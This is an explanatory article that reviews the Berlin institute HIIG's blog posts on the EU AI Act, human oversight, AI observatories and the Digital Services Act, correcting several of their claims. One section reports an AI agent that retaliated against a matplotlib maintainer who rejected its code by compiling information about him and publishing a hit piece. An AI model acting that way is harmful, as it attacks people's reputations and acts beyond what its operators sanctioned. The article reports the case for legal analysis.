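# HIIG's Digital Society Blog on AI governance and platform regulation

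## What is the Digital Society Blog, and who writes it?

The Digital Society Blog is published in German and English by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, a research institute in Berlin known by its German initials, HIIG. The institute's researchers and guest writers explain digital technology and the law around it, and they often take a side. Their subjects range from staff training to the climate impact of artificial intelligence (AI). The posts on AI and online platforms repeatedly refer to two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

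The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems, for example in hiring or policing, only under strict requirements. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its requirements due to apply in stages. In 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

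The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers online services that carry or display other people's content. Negotiators settled the text early on 23 April 2022 after 16 hours of talks, according to HIIG's *Cards on the table* (2026), a post on the blog. The law entered into force that November and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The law professor Peers (2026) distinguishes its rules for online platforms of every size from the stricter rules for very large online platforms and search engines. The threshold for the stricter rules is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

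### The institute

Three Berlin institutions founded HIIG: Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg, joined as a cooperation partner. A foundation, the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft, governs HIIG, and the three founders have permanent seats on its board, according to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*. Google provided the initial funding, and three German foundations have jointly funded the institute since 2025.

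HIIG's staff list has two research directors, Jeanette Hofmann and Wolfgang Schulz. Björn Scheuermann is associated research director, and Ingolf Pernice, a founding director, has retired. Hofmann is also the institute's elected speaker, and Karina Preiß is its managing director. Thomas Schildhauer, another founding director, is still listed as an academic director on the structure page but is not among the directors on the staff list.

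When HIIG reorganised its research in October 2025, it announced three areas and kept its existing focus on AI and society (HIIG, 2025). The three areas cover democratic change and knowledge; new technologies and the future of law; and innovation, entrepreneurship and society. HIIG's *Our Research* now lists the AI area under the longer name "Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence". Knowing an author's area helps readers identify their field. Most of the HIIG people who work on the DSA belong to the law area, which Matthias C. Kettemann heads. Theresa Züger heads the AI area, whose researchers ask how technology can serve sustainability, the public interest and democratic values.

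HIIG began research in October 2011 and became a non-profit limited company the following year, so its own publications give two founding dates. Its press release of October 2025 gives 2011, while *encore 2014* (2014), an issue of the institute's magazine, gives March 2012.

### The blog since 2012

The blog is about as old as the company. In *About the blog & Blogroll* (2016), an earlier description of the blog, HIIG counted more than 500 posts by more than 50 researchers since 2012. HIIG last edited that page in April 2018, so the count is at least eight years old, and the current landing page has no newer one. HIIG's descriptions of the blog don't include a launch day.

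The blog was running in both German and English by 6 May 2012, when *Job Announcement* (Pleiss, 2012) advertised for a student assistant who had worked with WordPress and loved social media. The English version was a few lines long and sent readers to "the German Blogpost" for the details. Other early entries, which HIIG keeps in its archive of posts on everyday life, are equally slight. In one, Julian Staben reported on a workshop about changes in the public sphere, which Schulz moderated. Another told readers that they could download the slides of a talk on deep packet inspection, a technique for reading the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network. The 500 posts therefore probably include many notices, and the figure is a poor guide to how many essays the institute had published by 2018.

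HIIG described the blog in those years as "a scientific platform for debates on internet and society". The nine sites recommended beneath that description suggest what kind of sites HIIG wanted the blog to be associated with. Four were German law blogs, including Verfassungsblog on constitutional law and Völkerrechtsblog on international law. The list also included Netzpolitik.org, a news site on digital rights, and the London School of Economics' blog on the impact of research.

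HIIG now says the blog offers "research-based analysis of developments in the digital society" from its own researchers and guests. Posts fall into five categories: artificial intelligence, policy and law, knowledge, innovation, and everyday life. HIIG also groups posts into dossiers on larger questions, such as platform governance or the future of the workplace. The categories are loose, so readers may find legal posts under both artificial intelligence and policy and law. "EU AI Act – Who fills the act with life?", a post about which authorities and companies will put the law into practice, is in the AI category with posts on a German text simplifier and six environmental projects. The policy and law category includes a piece on digital policy in the 2021 German election campaign. Subscribers to the HIIG Digest get new posts and videos by email once a month.

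### What a post looks like

On 7 July 2026, Kettemann and Schulz published *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), which defends the DSA against the charge that it is a censorship law. The post is about 2,250 words long. It opens with a long summary in bold and, like an academic article, uses short headings and author-year citations. It ends with a reference list, a disclaimer, and the names and roles of Kettemann (head of research for new technologies and the future of law) and Schulz (research director).

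The post has 14 references. Five are news reports and four are official documents, such as the European Convention on Human Rights and a press release from Republicans in the US Congress. Kettemann wrote or co-wrote another four, including a legal commentary with Schulz and other colleagues. The last is an earlier post on the same blog. This is respectable sourcing for an opinion piece, and readers can use it to check most of the factual claims. But the scholarly support comes almost entirely from the authors' own circle, so readers can't learn from the list what other DSA scholars think.

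The German version is titled *Zwischen Zensurvorwurf und Plattformmacht*. HIIG's page for its project on the law, *DSA research network*, lists the post only under that title, so someone compiling a bibliography could easily count it twice. The post was probably written in German first. The reference list has "Europarat" and "Deutscher Bundestag" where the English text has the Council of Europe and the German Bundestag, and its first entry is a 1958 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court that the English text never cites. HIIG does not say in its description of the blog that every post will appear in both languages.

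Some recent posts also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the web address changes. HIIG gets these from Zenodo, a public repository for research output. *Cards on the table*, from August 2026, has one in its header, and so does Ohnesorge's *Counting without accountability* (2025), a study of the reports that platforms must publish under the DSA. The July post has none, so readers have to cite the web page, which can change. According to the post's metadata, HIIG last modified it on 9 July, two days after publication. The page has no note of what changed. The change may have been minor, but readers can't ask about it in the comments because HIIG has closed them.

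The disclaimer reads, in part, "This post represents the view of the author". It uses the singular even under a text with two authors, which shows that the wording is standard, and HIIG makes the same point about all posts on the blog's landing page. A post therefore never commits the institute to a position, but readers may still link some posts to the institute more closely than others, depending on who wrote them. Jella Ohnesorge, who wrote the study of transparency reports, is a student assistant, so readers are unlikely to take her conclusions for the institute's policy. Schulz is one of two research directors, and the structure page also lists him as one of two chairmen of the governing foundation. His posts are still his own view, though a reader could reasonably think that his view carries some weight at the institute.

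### Who edits it, and on what terms

The editorial team consists of Frederik Efferenn, who heads science communication at HIIG, and Sarah Ziedler, a science communication officer. Preiß, the managing director, is legally responsible for the content of the whole website, according to HIIG's *Impressum*, the legal notice that German websites must provide.

It is not public whether anyone reviews a post before it appears. HIIG's description of the blog doesn't mention peer review, how the editors choose texts, or whether a second researcher reads drafts. Colleagues may read each other's posts, as they do in most research institutes, but an outsider can't count on it. HIIG's publication records list Ohnesorge's study under "Other publications", and the project page lists the July post under the same heading, apart from the journal articles. The safest assumption is therefore that posts are edited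 but not peer-reviewed.

Unless a page has a different notice, HIIG releases the contents of its website under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0 Germany licence. Anyone may copy, translate or adapt a post, even commercially, if they credit the source and release any adaptation under the same kind of licence.

### HIIG's other publications

HIIG lists the blog among the publications on its website, along with a journal, a magazine, a discussion paper series and an "Impact Publication Series". They are easy to confuse because they all deal with the internet and society, and the same researchers may write for several of them.

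Unlike HIIG's blog, discussion papers and magazine, *Internet Policy Review* is peer-reviewed. HIIG has published this open-access journal since 2012 without a commercial publisher or author fees, and describes its peer review as fast and open. The journal covers changes in public regulation and in companies' own policies that are likely to affect European societies, so its subjects overlap heavily with the blog's. HIIG uses its discussion papers for work at an earlier stage, to present current research results to a broad academic public and start debates between disciplines. *encore* is HIIG's magazine. Its 2014 issue combined the institute's research report for the year with essays on subjects as varied as hardware start-ups and a deal between Netflix and the cable company Comcast.

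Two pieces from September 2025 allow a close comparison between the journal and the blog. On the 17th, *Internet Policy Review* published *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), an article on the DSA's Transparency Database, where platforms file their reasons for removing or restricting content. Ohnesorge's blog post on the platforms' transparency reports followed on the 25th. The journal article has fields for the dates of receipt and review, a statement that the Dutch education ministry supported the work, and a declaration of no competing interests. Its licence is also looser than the blog's, because it requires credit but lets adaptations be released under different terms.

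Blog posts don't have to include any of this. Kettemann and Schulz's July 2026 post has no statement on funding or competing interests, although HIIG counts it among the publications of its DSA research network. A private foundation, Stiftung Mercator, pays for that network, but readers have to go to the project's own page to learn this.

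## What does the blog argue about the AI Act and the oversight of AI?

Ann-Kristin Ziesemer's *EU AI Act – Who fills the act with life?* (2023), published on 14 November while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, describes four levels at which it is decided what the law requires in practice. Legislators decide which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission can specify the requirements in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under a law. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, turn the requirements into technical instructions. At the fourth level, notified bodies decide whether a system complies, and national authorities approve those bodies.

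### One hiring system, four levels

For example, the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts job applications as a high-risk use. Because legislators chose this classification, the company selling the software must manage risks over the system's whole life, meet quality requirements for training and test data, keep records and inform users.

The AI Act sets broad requirements. Article 10, for instance, requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how to measure this. The Commission can add detail, and a harmonised standard can supply a method. If a company follows such a standard, its system is presumed to comply with the law. The company can also prove compliance by its own technical means, but Ziesemer expects this to be harder, more expensive and legally less secure. She concludes that the law's practical effect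 will depend largely on the standards.

The next step is the conformity assessment, and Ziesemer describes two routes. The provider can check its own system, or a notified body can decide on the basis of the technical documentation. She doesn't explain which systems take which route. Under Article 43 of the final law, providers check their own systems in every category on the law's list of high-risk uses except biometrics. This includes software for hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. Notified bodies also assess AI in some products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check under older laws.

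Nobody outside the company therefore has to examine the hiring software before it goes on sale. The national market surveillance authority, which polices products already in use, may be the first outsider to examine it. Ziesemer describes the authority's powers as far-reaching, since it can retrieve all the training and test data and, on reasonable grounds, request the source code.

### What became of the draft

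HIIG last modified Ziesemer's post on 5 August 2024, four days after the AI Act entered into force, but the opening still describes the Act as a draft under negotiation. The post now needs several corrections.

Ziesemer gives a maximum fine of 6% of global annual turnover. The final law allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, but only for banned practices. If the hiring company neglects its duties for high-risk systems, the maximum under Article 99 is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, with more lenient rules for small firms. For a large company, that maximum is about half of what the post suggests.

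Ziesemer was right about the importance of standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025). The two organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The hiring company can use the first standard to organise its internal checks, but it still has no harmonised standard for testing whether its training data is good enough.

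The missing standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and Parliament approved the following June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the duties for hiring software and similar systems were due to apply. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

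In *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* (2026), Parliament presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* on Verfassungsblog, one of the law blogs that HIIG used to recommend, called them "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that Brussels has only postponed the problem. Whether or not they are excessive, the delay will help the hiring company only if the standards are ready in time. If they are late again, the company will be in the same position in December 2027 as it would have been in August 2026.

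Ziesemer could not yet foresee how Germany would apply the law, but she noted that the conservative CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag seemed to expect a special role for the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency. Germany's implementing law of 2026 did put the agency at the centre of AI supervision. It also hosts the German coordinator for the DSA.

### Are the assessors independent?

Ziesemer ends her post by warning that notified bodies, which may be private companies, could become economically dependent on the clients they assess. She compares them with the auditors who certify company accounts. Some critics blamed this private form of supervision for the scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after auditors had approved its accounts for years. She writes that companies have to change their audit firm every ten years and that reformers also want to separate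 auditing from consulting. She found no such rules in the draft AI Act.

The final law deals with part of this. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also forbids them to do work that could compromise their judgement, in particular consultancy. This is one of the two safeguards that Ziesemer missed. Providers still have no duty to change assessors. Certificates expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system, but the provider can get a new one from the same body.

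The provider also normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so an assessor known for being strict could lose business. Ziesemer mentions one rule that limits this shopping around, which is that notified bodies must tell each other about negative decisions. It is also limited because the market surveillance authority itself assesses biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. Her worry therefore still holds, but less strongly than in 2023.

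It also concerns only a minority of the high-risk categories. Wirecard had an outside auditor, whereas the hiring company assesses itself. Ziesemer's comparison highlights a conflict of interest among assessors, but the lack of any outside assessor is a bigger weakness for most of the uses on the law's list.

### Would AI observatories help?

*Algorithms under scrunity [sic]: AI observatories as democratic infrastructure* (10 April 2026) proposes institutions, independent of both companies and the state, that would monitor AI systems in use, much as epidemiologists track diseases. They would typically bring together researchers, civil society groups, policymakers and the people the systems affect.

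The post gives observatories five functions. They would record who uses AI and for what, assess its effects on different groups, do independent research and explain the results to the public. The fifth function, "epistemic justice", means widening the range of people whose knowledge counts, for example by including Indigenous communities.

The post argues for a new kind of institution, an observatory, because the existing ones have defects. Regulators can enforce the law but often lack resources and act late. Companies, according to the post, usually design audits to limit their own liability. An observatory could look for patterns before anyone complains, and no company could suppress its findings.

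The main example is SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to detect welfare fraud. According to the post, SyRI disproportionately targeted poor neighbourhoods and migrant communities, and a court stopped it "only after years of discriminatory impact". The post argues that an observatory could have found the disparities earlier and given campaigners evidence.

The case offers limited support for that. Dutch civil society groups and a trade union brought the lawsuit, so SyRI already had organised critics. They lacked information because the government would not disclose how the risk model worked. The Hague District Court based its 2020 ruling largely on this secrecy. It found a breach of the right to private life and warned that the system could discriminate, but it did not establish years of actual discrimination. An observatory with no right to see the model would have faced the same obstacle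 as the campaigners. The post's more useful proposal, near the end, is that lawmakers should require developers and users of AI to give observatories data.

The other two cases have a similar problem, because researchers did the work without an observatory. For bias in hiring software the post cites a report by Upturn, a US non-profit, and for credit scoring a study by the economists Bartlett and colleagues. The post also misdescribes the credit study, citing it for the claim that lenders using data such as social media activity refuse loans to communities of colour. The study is about mortgage interest rates. Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than other borrowers with the same risk, and that the gap at online lenders was similar to or smaller than the gap at traditional ones.

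The post's list of existing observatories doesn't fit its own definition well. The definition includes independence, but the OECD's AI Policy Observatory belongs to an intergovernmental organisation, AI Watch to the European Commission, and Brazil's observatory to a national AI plan. The OECD's observatory tracks policies and national strategies in 69 countries, which is useful but very different from checking a welfare algorithm. Canada's university-led OBVIA comes closest. The post's figure of 29 member countries for the Global Partnership on AI was already out of date, because the partnership had combined with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, which brought the membership to 44.

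The post acknowledges that government or corporate funders may press observatories to soften their criticism. It also concedes that many observatories have precarious budgets, that none has an electoral mandate, and that institutions can ignore what they publish. The concession about funders weakens the post's earlier claim about suppression, since a funder who can soften a report has little need to suppress it. The post proposes funding observatories through research councils, independent commissions or funds with several donors. It concludes only that observatories funded this way could be a helpful addition to regulators.

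### Do humans in the loop make decisions better?

The AI Act also relies on people inside the organisations that use AI. Providers must design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. Philipp Mahlow, Theresa Züger and Lara Kauter discuss this in *AI under supervision: Do we need Humans in the Loop in automation processes?* (2024), which introduced an HIIG research project. They define the human in the loop broadly, as anyone who takes part in an automated process to improve it or monitor its decisions. This includes a doctor who checks an AI reading of an X-ray and a worker who cleans the training data.

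The three authors doubt that adding human oversight to an AI system is enough. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities combined the two and still wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay money. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Another is that reviewers can't correct a system they don't understand. There is also no single measure of a good decision, because a loan may be good for the bank and bad for the borrower.

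The post leaves these questions open because the case studies on lending and content moderation were still under way. A few months earlier, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) had reported that having a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

By March 2026 HIIG's project had produced an academic paper on lending and a code of conduct for content moderation. In *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), Kettemann and Efferenn concluded that organisations need the right people in the right positions, with clear responsibilities and real power to intervene. In their example of bank lending, a model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a credit officer then considers factors the model leaves out, such as a sound new business with a short credit history. Kettemann and Efferenn say that the model's result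 is therefore only the basis for a decision. This is too simple in law, because the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank has to show that its officers actually depart from the score when they should.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

Human oversight is harder still when software acts on its own for long periods. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) is about an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project requires a human contact who can take responsibility for changes. The agent then gathered public information about Shambaugh and published a post that portrayed him as insecure and afraid of competition. Search engines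 indexed the post, and journalists spread the story.

According to the post's Zenodo record, the authors work at HIIG and the Hans Bredow Institute. They say the law can hold someone responsible either for a harmful statement or for building or running a system capable of making one. They lean towards the second approach because they think no human decided what the agent would say.

That premise is less certain than the post suggests. Shambaugh later reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* that the agent's operator had come forward. He leaves open how far a person steered the attack and thinks it doesn't matter much, because personal harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. But it matters legally, because an operator who asked for the attack could be liable for the statement itself under ordinary defamation law. The argument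 for responsibility at the level of the system is much stronger if the agent acted alone.

The post also wrongly describes OpenClaw agents, the kind used here, as general-purpose AI models whose providers must already assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. A general-purpose model is something like OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which developers can build into many applications, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. An OpenClaw agent is one such application. The duty to reduce systemic risks also applies only to a subcategory of especially far-reaching models, and Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* likewise distinguishes standard models from those with systemic risk. The provider of the underlying model may therefore have duties, but the person who set up the agent doesn't acquire them simply by running it.

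### AI for the public interest

Much of the blog's work on AI is about building useful systems rather than restraining harmful ones. According to its topic page *Artificial intelligence and society*, HIIG is particularly interested in AI that serves the public interest and studies how people should build and govern it. Older posts in HIIG's AI listing approach this through individual projects. In one, researchers revisit their principles after developing Simba, an open-source tool that simplifies German texts. Another is about how Germany's planned data institute could serve the public interest, and a third draws lessons about participation from Common Voice, which collects speech recordings from volunteers.

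In *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026), Sadiem Youssef, Züger and Lena Winter describe their published dataset of 98 AI projects that claim to serve democracy, for example by summarising public discussions or detecting misinformation. They began with HIIG's earlier collection of public-interest projects and added some from Democratic Commons, a French-led initiative. They also drew on 50 projects that the Paris Peace Forum had chosen from 770 submissions to a call, and judged 24 of them relevant to democracy. They found the rest through web searches and professional contacts, and checked every project's website for an explicit claim to serve democracy.

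The dataset records each project's purpose, technology, owner, region and, where possible, funding. A "substantial number" of projects use AI to process language, which the authors link to the role of discussion in democracy. They also note that projects tend to wind down when their funding ends, and suggest checking again after a year.

The authors warn that the collection isn't representative and that they can't confirm any benefit to democracy. They are right to be cautious, because a search that relies on contacts and phrases such as "AI for democracy" will miss projects described in other terms. The dataset is best used as a list of candidates for study. HIIG is assessing three applications with Greenpeace and EconGood.

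### What the blog covers, and what it mostly leaves out

Public benefit and the environment are the most common subjects in HIIG's AI listing. Half of the twelve posts considered, six of them the newest there and six from around 2023 and 2024, are about AI for democracy, climate, environmental protection or other public purposes. Three are about oversight or regulation: Ziesemer's guide, the observatories post and the one on humans in the loop. Bias is another regular theme. For example, *One step forward, two steps back* (2024) argues that AI trained on historical data can reinforce old inequalities. The blog has also covered deepfake pornography, and the Digital Omnibus has since added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

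None of the twelve posts focuses on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, although the rules began to apply in August 2025, and the post on the MJ Rathbun case gets them wrong. In HIIG's journal, however, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) analysed the rules in the month the law entered into force. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* questioned whether authorities could enforce the rules and whether they would last.

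The blog discusses severe risks from advanced AI mainly to reject the idea. In "Forget the 'killing machine'", Kettemann and Efferenn respond to a *Der Spiegel* cover story that compared AI to the atomic bomb. They object that the story mixes chatbots, drones and combat jets with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses humans at any intellectual task), which they say does not exist. The magazine quoted estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Kettemann and Efferenn reply that there is no scientific way to test such figures. They would rather discuss biased lending, opaque decisions at work and the negotiations on autonomous weapons that states have held at the United Nations since 2014.

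Kettemann and Efferenn are right that the magazine's examples involve very different technologies, and the negotiations deserve the attention. But being unable to calculate the probability of a catastrophe is not evidence that it is low. They also rely on the principle that machines "do not simply act" and that people deploy them. That principle addresses who should be responsible, but not whether the people in charge will be able to control a very capable system, which is the question behind Hinton's and Amodei's warnings. A week earlier, the blog had described an agent that attacked a stranger's reputation, apparently without anyone telling it to.

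## What does the blog argue about platform regulation?

The blog's writers defend the DSA but think platforms have complied with it poorly. Daniel Pothmann's *Cards on the table* (August 2026) is a good place to start because it explains the law's main duties ahead of the EU's 2027 review.

### How the DSA works

Under Article 34, very large online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must examine their advertising, content moderation and the recommender systems that choose what users see. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. For example, a video platform that finds its recommendations are keeping children awake could turn off autoplay for young users. The company should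 be able to show that it made a serious effort to reduce the risk, even if it doesn't eliminate it.

Pothmann notes that it is still unclear whether a platform's system must cause a harm or only make it worse. He also finds the companies' first risk reports not very meaningful. If a company describes a risk vaguely, nobody can judge whether its remedy is adequate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* similarly concluded that the first round of reports, from nineteen services, "falls far short" of its potential. Outside auditors must check the companies' compliance, but Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined nineteen services' audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency data.

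Platforms must also publish transparency reports on their content moderation and give researchers access to data. Researchers can study publicly accessible data, and those vetted by a national coordinator can also request internal data. However, in the University of Vienna working paper *Favouring Platforms over Citizens*, Falkner (2026) cites a study of 27 data requests which found that meaningful data "remains hard to obtain".

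The European Commission supervises the very large services, and the Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller ones. Pothmann worries that this fragments responsibility. The Commission also holds the most important powers, and it is under geopolitical pressure.

### The fines so far

Under Article 74, the Commission can fine the provider of a very large platform up to 6% of its total annual worldwide turnover. Pothmann calculates that this could be more than $5 billion "for Instagram alone", but he uses only Instagram's projected revenue for 2025. Instagram is a service of Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion that year, so the maximum would be about $12 billion.

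Pothmann also suggests that the authorities could simply cut off a service throughout the EU. The actual power is much narrower, as Falkner explains. If all other powers have failed and serious harm continues, the Commission can ask a national coordinator to ask a court for a temporary restriction.

His amounts for the three fines are correct. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmark, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In May, it fined Temu €200 million for basing its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July, it fined AliExpress €550 million for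 failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

AliExpress called its fine disproportionate (Jahangir, 2026) and plans to appeal (DW, 2026). The fine is the largest under the DSA so far, but Eunews (2026) puts it at less than 1% of the €120 billion turnover of Alibaba, AliExpress's parent company. If the maximum fine is based on that turnover, the Commission could have imposed one about thirteen times as large.

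Pothmann promised that a second part, on current proceedings and their political background, would follow "soon". In late October 2026, HIIG's *Platform governance* dossier, which lists posts on the subject, still didn't include it. The first part's reference list contains five works that he doesn't cite in the text, including one on TikTok's addictive design, so he may already have collected material for the second.

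### What do the transparency reports reveal?

Ohnesorge read two rounds of transparency reports, mostly covering 2024, from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok and X to see how each company had interpreted its duties. She concluded that the reports don't make the companies accountable for how they moderate illegal content.

One reason is that the companies use different categories. LinkedIn has "Illegal or harmful speech", Facebook separates hate speech from misinformation, and Pinterest names the law that a post may have broken. Many cases also end up in a vague catch-all category. Facebook received 248,748 user notices about illegal content in one period and classed 113,638 of them, about 46%, as "other illegal content".

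Figures within a single report can also be impossible to connect. Facebook lists official orders by country in one table and by type of content in another, so readers can't find out how many orders Italy issued about terrorism. Most of the companies don't say what they did in response to an order, but Pinterest reports whether it deactivated a post, blocked it in certain countries or limited its distribution.

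Ohnesorge reports that Snapchat received 82,011 notices about possible false information in the first half of 2024. It deleted 106 pieces of content, warned 255 accounts and locked 12. She calls the number of actions "absurdly low". The figures support her point that outsiders can't tell why the company acted in some cases and not in others. They don't show that Snapchat ignored valid complaints, because users can report any post they dislike and false information is often legal.

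She also writes that platforms don't have to delete content when a national authority sends them an order under Article 9. This is true only of the DSA, which requires platforms to tell the authority what they did. As Falkner notes, the Commission has clarified that the duty to comply doesn't come from the DSA. It can still come from national law, for example through a court injunction.

The study covers only social media, and the reports predate the EU's standard template. Ohnesorge expects the template to make reports easier to compare, but says it leaves out what kind of action a platform took. Other specialists share her overall view. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), 30 experts at a workshop in October 2025 concluded that the DSA was failing to deliver the promised transparency.

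### From too little removal to too much

The blog's first assessment of the DSA in practice focused on platforms that did too little. Six weeks after the European elections of June 2024, Watolla and Kettemann (2024) reported in *Navigating platform power* that researchers had found no major disinformation incident, but warned that chatbots had given voters wrong information about how to vote. They also cited the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that five large platforms had taken no visible action on 45% of the disinformation it examined.

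Watolla and Kettemann took this figure as a sign that platforms were not yet meeting their duties. It is weak evidence of that, because a platform can make a post less prominent without anyone noticing, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to remove every false statement.

Two years later, Kettemann's emphasis had changed. In a July 2026 post, Kettemann and Schulz treat the removal of lawful content as seriously as the failure to remove illegal content. Expectations of transparency had also fallen. Watolla and Kettemann had looked forward to the first risk assessments as a basis for research, but in August 2026 Pothmann described how little those reports revealed.

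### Is the DSA a censorship law?

Kettemann and Schulz argue that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is not censorship. Under German law, they write, censorship means that the state controls media before publication to suppress unwelcome political speech, and the DSA doesn't set up any such control. In their view, it protects speech from the power of private companies, because users can now challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, first with the platform and then before an outside dispute body.

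The post presents these rights as duties of very large platforms, but smaller ones have the same duties unless they are run by a micro or small business. The rights are also a little weaker than the post suggests, because a dispute body can't impose a binding decision on the platform, so a user may still have to go to court.

Critics particularly dislike trusted flaggers, the organisations that a Digital Services Coordinator approves to report illegal content. Platforms must prioritise reports from these flaggers. Kettemann and Schulz answer that trusted flaggers "report; they do not decide on removals". But they accept that state funding for civil society groups is sensitive and requires transparency.

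They attribute overblocking, the removal of lawful content, to incentives. If the law punishes a platform more for leaving illegal content online than for deleting lawful content, the platform will delete when in doubt. They want the coordinators to make clear that careless overblocking can itself be a systemic risk, an idea they take from a study for the Bundesnetzagentur. They also recommend better cooperation between human moderators and software, citing a 2025 code of conduct on human and machine decisions in content moderation. That code is a proposal by Kettemann, Pothmann and four other researchers, and has no connection with the official DSA codes on hate speech and disinformation.

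### The case from the US Congress

Republican staff make the opposing case in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), using documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. They mainly argue that the DSA pressures platforms to remove more than the law requires, because it defines systemic risks broadly enough to include lawful speech and allows enormous fines. They add that most platforms have one set of rules for the whole world, so changes made to satisfy EU regulators also affect Americans.

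The staff apply this reasoning to several parts of the law. The official codes of conduct are voluntary in name, but the Commission treats them as a benchmark for compliance. Trusted flaggers must be independent of platforms but need not be independent of governments, and the Commission and the French education ministry support one French flagger, e-Enfance. Platforms also pay the fee when they lose before a dispute body, which the staff say encourages them to delete reported content. This last argument is weak, because a platform also pays if it loses to a user whose post it wrongly deleted.

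The best-known example comes from a closed Commission workshop in May 2025. According to the staff, an exercise there classified the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* supplies the missing context. The fictional user in the exercise had posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl.

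The staff's other examples are also weaker than they look. The French police asked X to remove a post about immigration in June 2023, more than two months before the DSA's duties applied to X. The emails pressing companies to join the disinformation code date from 2021, before the DSA was law. A Polish institute reported a TikTok post criticising electric cars, but TikTok found no violation and left it up. The House Judiciary Democrats say platforms removed the post in only one of the national cases, a German complaint about a call for deportations.

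The House Judiciary Committee staff also claim that the law targets American companies and that Booking.com is the only very large European platform apart from pornography sites. They overlook Zalando, the Berlin fashion retailer in the first group of very large platforms. Marketplaces with Chinese roots have received the two largest fines since then.

Their strongest evidence is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent Elon Musk in August 2024, a few hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton warned about "spillovers" into the EU and said he would make full use of his powers. Although Breton resigned the next month, he had warned a company he supervised about a political conversation before it took place.

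### Does the German definition answer the complaint?

The German definition of censorship covers only state control before publication, so it doesn't resolve the Republicans' complaint about indirect pressure. They mostly object that officials lead platforms to delete posts or rewrite their rules after the posts have appeared. This isn't censorship under the German definition, but it could still be an unjustified restriction of free speech. German law allows for that possibility, since it also requires the state to justify restrictions that take effect after publication.

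Kettemann and Schulz use an example that goes beyond their own definition. To show that American critics have double standards, they cite Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who publicly pressed Disney to take the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air. Carr threatened broadcasters with licence reviews, but he didn't inspect Kimmel's scripts before broadcast. If his actions endangered free speech, as the example implies, then European officials can endanger it in a similar way.

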